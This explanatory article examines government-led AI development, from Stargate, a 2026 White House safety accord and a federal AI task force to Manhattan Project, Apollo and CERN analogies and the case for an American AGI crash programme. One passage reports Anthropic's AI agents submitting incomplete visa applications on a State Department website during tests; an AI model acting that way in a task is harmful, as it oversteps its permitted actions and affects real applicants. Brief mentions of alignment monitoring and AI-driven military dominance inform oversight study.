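# Government-led AI development programmes and where AI developers stand on them

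## What counts as a government-led AI programme

Private companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, using private capital. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI raise money from investors or draw on the profits of a parent company. They train their models in very large data centres, own the finished models and choose who gets access. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, Anthropic had opened its model Mythos only to a small group of partners, such as large technology firms and banks, and had just added 150 organisations to that group.

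Since 2024, official bodies, researchers and company heads have proposed that governments lead AI development, as they led the building of the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the European particle-physics laboratory CERN. It can be hard to tell whether a policy counts as government-led, because governments deal with AI companies in many ways that fall well short of leading them, and sometimes announce those dealings as if they were national projects.

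In this debate, a developer is a company or laboratory that trains advanced AI models. Training means running a program over very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights, until its outputs are useful. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ.

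### Four questions

A government-led AI programme is an effort to build AI in which the state sets the aim, supplies or commands the main resources, and has a say over the results. Four questions show whether a given effort fits:

- Who sets the aim?
- Who pays?
- Who owns the resulting model?
- Who decides on its release and use?

For an ordinary frontier model the answer is "the company" every time.

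Setting the aim means deciding what a developer is to build. A president does this when he orders a model for a stated purpose and gives someone the job of producing it, but not when he only says he wants his country to be first in AI. Payment includes resources other than money. Compute, electricity, building sites and skilled staff are all scarce, so a state that can direct them to a project has supplied its resources even if a company pays the bill. Ownership means owning the model's weights. The decision on release and use covers who may have the model, what they may do with it, and who can withdraw it.

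An effort counts as government-led if the state controls both its aim and its resources, and either owns the results or decides on their release. Ownership isn't required because a government might leave the weights with a contractor and still control their use. A test that required only one of these four conditions would include any industry that a government regulates or subsidises. Requiring all four would limit the category to state laboratories and exclude every partnership with a private firm.

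### Degrees of state involvement

Several arrangements lie between a company left to itself and a state-run laboratory. The table orders them roughly by how firmly they bind the company.

| Degree | Who sets the aim | Who pays | Who owns the model | Who decides on release and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Company | Company | Company | Company, within limits set by the state |
| Purchase | Company | Company; the state pays to use the model | Company | Company; a contract governs the state's own use |
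| Subsidy | Company | Company and state | Company | Company |
| Joint programme | State, with companies | State and companies | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Public stake | Company | Company, with the state as an investor | Company, which the state partly owns | Company; the state too, if its shares carry votes |
| Compulsion | State, for whatever its order covers | Company or state | Company | State, for whatever its order covers |
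| State-run laboratory | State | State | State | State |

Regulation gives a government a say only over release and use, and often only a small one. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced systems and asked for a month of access to models before their release. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials who see a model a month early may spot a danger in time to warn of it, but the company still releases the model. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, though one month of early access is easier for companies to support than three.

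When a government buys an AI model, it contributes public money only after the model exists. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* describes one example, a June 2026 national security memorandum in which the White House told the Department of War to revise its buying procedures so that it can adopt advanced models from several vendors faster. The buyer gets the use of a model on agreed terms, and running the model on government machines does not by itself make the government its owner. For example, OpenAI has deployed frontier models to the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, to run on their supercomputers, according to Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025).

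A subsidy puts public money into building the model, through a grant, a cheap loan, a tax credit, or land and electricity below the market price. This changes the answer to who pays, but not the answers to the other questions unless the government attaches conditions. A joint programme also changes who sets the aim, since the state chooses the problem and the companies contribute models, machines or staff. The current American example is the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. Officials met 24 technology companies about it in December 2025, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025).

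A public stake changes the answer about ownership, because the government holds shares in the company, but it may change nothing else if those shares carry no votes. Compulsion changes the answers about aim and use. The main US law for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require them to accept and prioritise certain government orders. All four answers change at once only in a state-run laboratory.

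Governments can start at any point on this scale and combine its degrees. A stronger hold on a company does not always amount to leadership. A state that owns a tenth of a developer's shares but has no votes has a stronger hold on the company than a partner in a joint programme does, yet it directs nothing. Regulation, purchase, subsidy and a public stake cannot meet the definition on their own. A joint programme can meet it if the state provides a main part of the resources and keeps a say over the results. Compulsion can also meet it if the order concerns what a company builds. An order that only gives the government priority in buying a finished product counts as purchase, even though the company must comply.

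### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his second inauguration, Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to speed up the supply of electricity.

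The companies had set the aim and private investors were to pay, although the setting and the sum made the plan resemble a national project. OpenAI would own the models it trained in the new data centres and decide on their release. Trump's offer could be called a mild subsidy, since faster permits or power connections lower a builder's costs, but it gave the government no claim on the results.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

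On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Other guests at the meeting, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

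In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump uses "super intelligence", the term in the Accord's name, as a new label for AI in general, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to adopt it and propose a federal definition within 60 days. The Accord therefore concerns the frontier models that companies already train.

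Its signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They commit themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models that break into technical systems;
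- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they reveal.

The Accord is not law. Business Standard notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. It leaves standards to regular meetings among the companies. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

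On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatory companies (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI) and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The commitment on independent board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same day to review compliance.

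The dates make the Accord easier to check but do not make it legally binding, so a company that misses one breaks its promise without breaking the law. In 2023 leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden on safety, which covered internal and external security testing. After the November 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep these commitments. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies that did not confirm their commitments had not necessarily withdrawn them, and several companies had made progress on their pledges by then, but it is clearly uncertain whether voluntary promises to one administration will last under the next.

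The Accord changes very little on the four questions. Each company chooses what to build, pays for it and for its own auditor, and owns the weights. No official gets a vote on release under any of the four layers. The Accord currently sits just below regulation, and would become regulation if its steps were turned into law, which the signatories accept may one day make sense.

### The Super Intelligence Force

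On 4 October 2026, five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He serves with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

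Of the three cases, the Force sounds most like a state programme, since it has a national aim, a chain of command up to the president and senior officials in charge. So far, it has done the work of a committee. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. That window closes in mid-February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, three committees deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Clayton also helps to lead a working group on carrying out the Accord. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory.

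Accounts of the announcement and the first meeting mention no budget. The White House has published few details and may yet announce funding, but Congress controls federal spending, and there is no sign that it has authorised the Force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

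The evidence on the Force's powers is more mixed. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders have warned companies they will not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate repairs, but that their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. In one case, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. Clayton said that officials immediately told the company to help those affected, repair the weaknesses and prevent a recurrence. He wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

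Other bodies hold the legal authority behind such instructions. Clayton said that enforcement would run through the FTC or the Justice Department, CNA reported. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Developers have reason to listen to the Force because of its members' other offices, since Ferguson chairs the FTC and Michael holds a senior post in a department that buys AI models.

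The Force therefore has an aim for federal agencies, but it does not tell any developer what to build. It funds no training, owns no weights and has no authority to approve or block a release. Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. If Congress imposed that duty, it would be regulating developers. Officials would learn of failures sooner, but the companies would still decide which models to build, and would still finance, own and release them.

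## The historical models: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and CERN

People who want the state to lead AI development usually point to older projects in which one or more states set the aim and paid for the work. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, Apollo landed people on the Moon, and CERN has run shared European particle accelerators since the 1950s. The three projects worked in very different ways.

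### The Manhattan Project

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis, such as Leó Szilárd, feared that Germany would turn it into a weapon first, and the US government started a bomb project. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command of it in September 1942. He had to produce enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and get a working design from the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory, and the University of California ran it under contract.

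The Army had no factories or engineers for this kind of work, so the government paid for and owned the plants, while companies built and ran them. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the chemical company DuPont made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The US government still owns its nuclear weapons laboratories and hires contractors to run them.

DuPont was reluctant to join the project. Critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its gunpowder sales in the First World War, and nobody had ever made plutonium on an industrial scale. Groves told the company that no other firm could do the job, according to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, and DuPont's president agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt, according to the Nuclear Museum. A government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information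 office, describes the contract. It was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the government reimbursed DuPont's costs and paid a set fee, which the company limited to one dollar. The government received all patent rights from the project and in return took on DuPont's liability for damage.

DuPont also vowed to leave the bomb business after the war, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records, and General Electric took over Hanford in 1946. But in 1950 DuPont agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms, for another dollar, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

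Other contractors gave up the rights to their inventions too. According to *MDH B1V13 General Patents*, a volume of the project's official history, Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents. To do this, they added a short clause to new contracts assigning all rights to the government, and renegotiated the old ones. They also arranged for the Patent Office to keep applications secret.

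Groves divided the work so that most people knew only their own part of it. Workers at Oak Ridge enriched uranium without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. Soviet spies at Los Alamos still managed to pass on the design of the plutonium bomb. An essay in Common Dreams argues that secrecy also suppressed scientists' dissent, even after the German threat had largely subsided. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman to restrict the bomb's use, but it did not reach him before the attack on Hiroshima.

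The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took command, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then moved the work to a civilian commission and kept the plants and their nuclear material under government control. The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

### Apollo

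In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, ran the Apollo programme, wrote the specifications, checked the work and flew the missions, but industry built nearly all the hardware. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each made one stage of the Saturn V rocket. North American also made the command module that carried the crew, and Grumman made the lander. In the mid-1960s, about ten contractor employees worked for NASA for every person on the agency's own staff.

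Unlike DuPont, these companies expected a profit. NASA began mostly with cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which suit work that nobody can price in advance but give a contractor little reason to hurry or economise. Later in the decade it moved its largest contracts to incentive fees, which rose or fell with cost, punctuality and performance. NASA could judge performance because it employed engineers who understood the hardware as well as the contractors did. Even so, in January 1967 a fire in a command module built by North American killed three astronauts during a ground test, and NASA flew no crews for 21 months while the module was being redesigned.

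Apollo was far more open than the Manhattan Project, and NASA broadcast the landings live. Some rocket technology stayed restricted because it could also be used in missiles. The government owned the spacecraft and, by default, any inventions made under NASA contracts, although NASA could waive that right. The contractors kept their factories and skills and went on selling to NASA and the Air Force.

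Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. NASA made five more landings, the last in December 1972, and cancelled three others as its budget shrank. Political support for Apollo faded once the United States had won the race to the Moon. Annual funding for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of US economic output.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954 as an open-ended programme of physics research that none of them could afford alone. They also wanted to stop their best scientists from leaving for the United States, according to Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories and want a body like CERN for AI.

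A council of member states governs CERN. Each state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority, as Chatham House explains. The treaty requires members to contribute every year, roughly in proportion to national income, which allows CERN to plan decades ahead. Hoos and Irgens stress that all this money is public, so no company can buy influence over the research.

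CERN's own staff build and run the accelerators. Most of the physicists who use them work for universities and institutes elsewhere and return home with what they have learned. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, over about a decade. Companies supply magnets and other parts on ordinary commercial contracts and have no claim on the discoveries.

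CERN's treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. The World Wide Web began at CERN, which gave up its rights to the software in 1993 so that anyone could use it. CERN is therefore a good guide to how states can share an expensive machine, but a much less useful one to how they would share a dangerous or very valuable product, because its members have never had to divide one.

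### Two computing programmes that fell short

Governments have also tried to lead the development of AI itself. In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other electronics firms lent researchers to a central institute in Tokyo. The planners chose a single technical approach, logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The programs were to run on special machines with many processors working at once.

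By 1992 the institute had working prototypes, but they could not reason or converse as the planners had hoped, and there was hardly any market for them. Ordinary commercial processors had improved so quickly that special hardware was no longer worth its price. The AI systems that succeeded later learned from data and relied little on hand-written rules.

The US Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983, partly in response to Japan. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers and AI software. It tied the research to three military products: a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle followed roads on a test site, but it was slow and made errors when it met shadows or changes in light. Programs meant to imitate experts worked on narrow problems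 and failed outside them. In the late 1980s DARPA's managers cut the AI work and moved money towards fast computers. The initiative ended without producing the machine intelligence it had aimed for, but it left better parallel computers and a generation of trained researchers.

Both programmes had a national aim, public money and the help of industry, but they were much smaller than Apollo, so they are weak evidence about what a crash programme could do. Their main lesson is the risk of relying on one technical approach. Groves funded several ways of making bomb material at the same time because he did not know which would work. Japan's planners committed to one approach to AI, which turned out to be the wrong one despite ten years of steady funding.

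### The argument from analogy

The successes have had far more influence on AI policy than the failures. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects several examples. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The order that launched the Genesis Mission also compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. CAFE, a legal commentary site, found it telling that Trump chose a bomb project as the model for a science programme rather than Apollo or the Human Genome Project.

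People who make these comparisons reason that the state once took a hard technical goal, put one authority in charge, spent whatever was necessary and succeeded within a few years, so it could do the same with AI. But the Manhattan Project is a single case, and nobody can know what would have happened under a different arrangement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that some of the AI governance researchers who draw lessons from nuclear history raise these problems. The argument therefore depends on whether AI shares the conditions that allowed state command to work. The four most important are a known end point, the absence of a commercial market, scarce materials under state control, and experts whom the state can bring together.

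### A known end point

Groves and NASA both knew what success would look like. Physicists could also work out a good deal in advance. In 1942 some worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others showed by calculation that it would not, as Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts. The uncertainty was mostly about how to reach the goal. In 1944 Los Alamos found that its first design for a plutonium bomb would fail, and it switched to another that some of its staff had already begun to study. Money and central authority help a great deal when everyone agrees on the goal and there are several possible ways to reach it.

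AGI is not a goal of this kind, because definitions of it differ and officials could declare success early or keep moving the target. Developers know that more compute and better training methods tend to produce more capable models, but they cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do or how it will behave. The Japanese project shows the risk of choosing a measurable substitute, since its engineers built very fast reasoning machines that turned out not to be intelligent.

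This condition fails for AGI. It holds much better for narrow aims, such as building a model that finds security flaws in government software, because officials can test whether the model finds them.

### No commercial market

Atomic bombs in the 1940s and Moon landings in the 1960s had no private demand, so neither would have happened without the state. Frontier AI already has paying customers and investors. The Stargate partners, for example, made their plans without a federal order to build.

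The economic historian Adam Tooze considers AI's dependence on financial markets the decisive difference. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas an end to the AI boom might. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of his *Financial Times* column, Tooze explains how this dependence arose. After the Cold War, research spending moved from governments to companies. Technology firms first paid for AI out of their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the costs grew. Tooze accepts that the nuclear arms race also enriched private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed, but their customer was always the government, which could stop buying.

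The existence of a market weakens the case for state command, because frontier models get built without the state stepping in. If it did step in, it would meet much stiffer resistance than Groves did. DuPont could hand over its patents for a dollar because it did not want a future in atomic weapons. An AI developer that accepted the same terms would be giving up its main business.

The condition does hold for some kinds of AI work that companies have little reason to pay for. Chatham House lists shared tests of model reliability, tools for auditing models, and data for measuring harmful bias. Everyone would benefit from these, including competitors who had paid nothing, so private firms may produce too few of them. A public programme to produce them would be closer to Apollo or CERN than one to build a better general-purpose model.

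### Scarce materials

An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and in wartime America only the government's plants could make them in quantity. The government therefore controlled the weapon by controlling the plants, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 preserved that control.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are intangible. But they also note that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. They add that a thief can copy a model's weights without repeating the training, whereas plutonium cannot be copied.

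The US government also does not own the supply of advanced chips. Private companies design them, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and cloud companies and developers buy them. The government can restrict exports, and it could use the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first. The condition holds in part, because these considerable powers would allow the government to slow others down or equip a project of its own. They would not give it the monopoly that Groves had.

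### Expertise that the state can assemble

The Manhattan Project recruited university physicists and European refugees, who had few other places to do such work and a strong reason to do it. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons were about talent and steady research funding, and that China is now applying them while the United States risks forgetting them. On that view, a government should give priority to the long investment in people that made the wartime sprint possible over copying the sprint itself.

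Today's leading AI researchers mostly work for the developers, which offer them high pay, large amounts of compute and the newest models. Chatham House warns that a public institution without access to the most capable systems would struggle to attract and keep researchers, and would have to compete with industry on incentives. A state laboratory built from scratch would have this problem because it would start without such systems.

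When Groves lacked chemical engineers, however, he hired DuPont, and NASA hired most of the aerospace industry. A government could likewise hire AI developers as contractors and use their staff where they already work. The condition can therefore hold if the companies agree or the government compels them, and if the government has enough experts of its own to judge their work.

Fear of a rival could make agreement easier. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for scientists' reasons for building something so dangerous, and found them eerily similar to arguments AI developers make now. This is probably the closest parallel between the two cases. But it explains why people keep building, which AI developers already do without a government in command.

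### Gibbons's critique and the reply to it

Gibbons's objection extends beyond whether a state project would succeed to the nuclear comparisons themselves, which she thinks are steering AI policy off course. She says analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She argues that a closer look at them shows the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A race to build faster would leave it with less of both.

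Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear command useful as a warning against leaving so much to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make enormous decisions more or less alone when they release a model. She thinks the analogy misleads about how the harm happens, because a launch kills directly and within minutes, while a released model does harm later, through its many users, some of whom may want to build biological weapons or attack power grids. Nuclear weapons also have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

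The Manhattan Project produced a few objects that the government could lock away. A finished AI model, by contrast, is useful largely because many people can use it. A government running an AI programme would therefore still face the decision about release that companies face now, and the decision would be no easier.

The best reply comes from Hatz, who published her review of 43 works on AI and nuclear history about a year before Gibbons wrote. She agrees that the two technologies differ greatly, because AI is software, has uses across the whole economy, and is developed mainly by private companies. But she argues that most researchers who use the comparison do not need the technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. They also use it as a reminder that governments once seriously discussed very radical proposals,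 including international control of all dangerous nuclear work, and as a warning about what may fail. Toby Ord, one of the researchers she covers, concludes from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that even extreme secrecy would not keep rivals far behind. He therefore rejects plans to leave AI safety work until just before a project reaches powerful AI, because the project's lead would be too short for that work.

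Hatz's reply is a good defence of studying the Manhattan Project, but it does not support the argument that state command would deliver AGI as quickly as it delivered the bomb. Hatz herself says that copying a policy directly from one field to the other requires a close similarity between them, which the uses she defends do not require. The prediction about AGI does require it, and AGI and the bomb are not closely similar in their end point or their market.

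## The proposal for an American crash programme to reach AGI first

Two documents from 2024 brought prominence to the idea that the American state should race to AGI. One is a recommendation to Congress from an official commission on China, and the other is a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Both describe a crash programme, a state project that accepts high cost and duplicated effort to reach one goal fast.

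### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, but it cannot start or fund programmes itself. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, makes 32 recommendations, and the first is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, though they voted on it as a whole and not on this recommendation separately.

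The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second. MeriTalk quoted the definition with "usurp" where the commission's text now has "surpass", which suggests the definition was drafted hastily.

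The commission asks Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asks Congress to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items that AI development needs. This is the higher of two priority levels in a system based on the Defense Production Act, and a supplier must fill a DX order before any other. The programme would get Nvidia's chips, data-centre space and the transformers that connect data centres to the grid before other customers. The rating would not let the government seize a company or its models.

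The recommendation does not specify a budget, agency, leader or deadline. It also leaves open whether rival developers would merge, whether their foreign staff could take part, and what the programme would do if its models proved hard to control. In an interview with Axios (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". The government would therefore set the goal and provide much of the money, but the commission does not say who would own the model or decide on its release.

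There is no sign that Congress has funded such a programme, but it has ordered a study. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. The defence policy act for 2026 contains a similar provision for an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" of senior officials (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). The committee's tasks include shaping the Pentagon's strategy for advanced AI (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to Lawfare, it must also forecast how AI will develop and assess adversaries' progress.

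That act became law on 18 December 2025. It gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to form the committee, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress has in effect asked for the analysis that should have come before the commission's recommendation.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

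Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he published his essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024, he had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted. He therefore has a financial stake in some of his predictions. *Situational Awareness* calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

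His chapter on the state, *IV. The Project*, is mainly a prediction, though he also thinks a state project is the least bad option. He expected alarm to spread through Washington around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He predicted that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030.

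He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the state, the cloud providers and the AI developers. He does not think the government needs to own the companies. The developers would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Companies would later be free to pursue civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

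It is too early to judge the forecast, since the period it covers has just begun. The technical part looks more plausible than it did in 2024. Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) already describes coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. The evidence for the political part is mixed. Washington became much more concerned with frontier AI in 2026, but it responded with the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force, which leave the developers separate and in charge of their own models.

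This would probably not trouble Aschenbrenner. He compares AI with Covid in early 2020, when officials dismissed the threat until March and Congress then approved trillions of dollars within weeks. If governments respond to AI in the same way, an uneventful 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast, and the forecast will be hard to refute before the end of 2028.

### The argument in five premises

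Neither document sets out the case for racing step by step. Put together, it needs five premises:

- AGI is near.
- The first state to have it will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
- China is racing for AGI, or would steal it.
- A state programme would get there sooner, or more securely, than companies would.
- Racing does not itself bring on the disaster it is meant to prevent.

All five have to be true for a crash programme to make sense. If any is false, a more modest policy, such as better security at the companies, might still be justified.

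### How near AGI is

The evidence that AGI is near consists of recent progress and expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists.

This range is a problem for a crash programme, which needs AGI to arrive within a fairly narrow period. If companies reach it in 2027 or 2028, the state will hardly have time to organise anything. Aschenbrenner himself recalls that the government's first uranium committee, formed in 1939, was so slow that Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. If AGI is 20 years away, a sprint would spend enormous sums on today's methods, which may be the wrong ones.

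Supporters can reply that a government must prepare for AGI to arrive early because that would be the most dangerous case. Aschenbrenner says that if a state project is coming anyway, it should start early enough to spend a couple of years on security and organisation. That is a good reason to plan now and secure what already exists, but a much weaker reason to commit the country to a race.

### Whether the first state would gain a decisive advantage

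Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that superintelligence would make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of his essays (2024) describes the expected advantage as both economic and military.

The usual explanation for such a large effect is that AI would speed up AI research. One example comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who led the data company Scale AI at the time. It describes 10,000 copies of a hypothetical system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

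They distinguish two kinds of military advantage that might result. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly", those weapons would no longer deter it, because AI would have found every submarine and mobile launcher or made missile defence reliable.

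Katzke and Futerman (2024) show in *The Manhattan Trap* that the stronger claim holds only if the improvement is sudden and can defeat nuclear retaliation. Rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to erase the lead.

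A supporter of racing can reasonably answer that no government would want to bet its survival on Fearon being right. But that answer applies to superintelligence, and the commission asked for AGI. Katzke and Futerman point out that the advantage from AGI might go to whichever state spreads it through its economy fastest, even if another state built it first. In that case, the United States would do better to help its firms and armed forces use AI than to race to build AGI first. The commission's plan therefore depends on AGI turning into superintelligence very quickly, an assumption the commission never states in its recommendation.

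### The evidence on China's aims

When the commission published its report, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics soon noticed that the report doesn't support this. It is almost 800 pages long and has a chapter on competition in emerging technologies, but it mentions AGI only where it recommends racing for it. It also refers to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3", and describes OpenAI, a company, as a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the text, though they don't show that Helberg was wrong about China.

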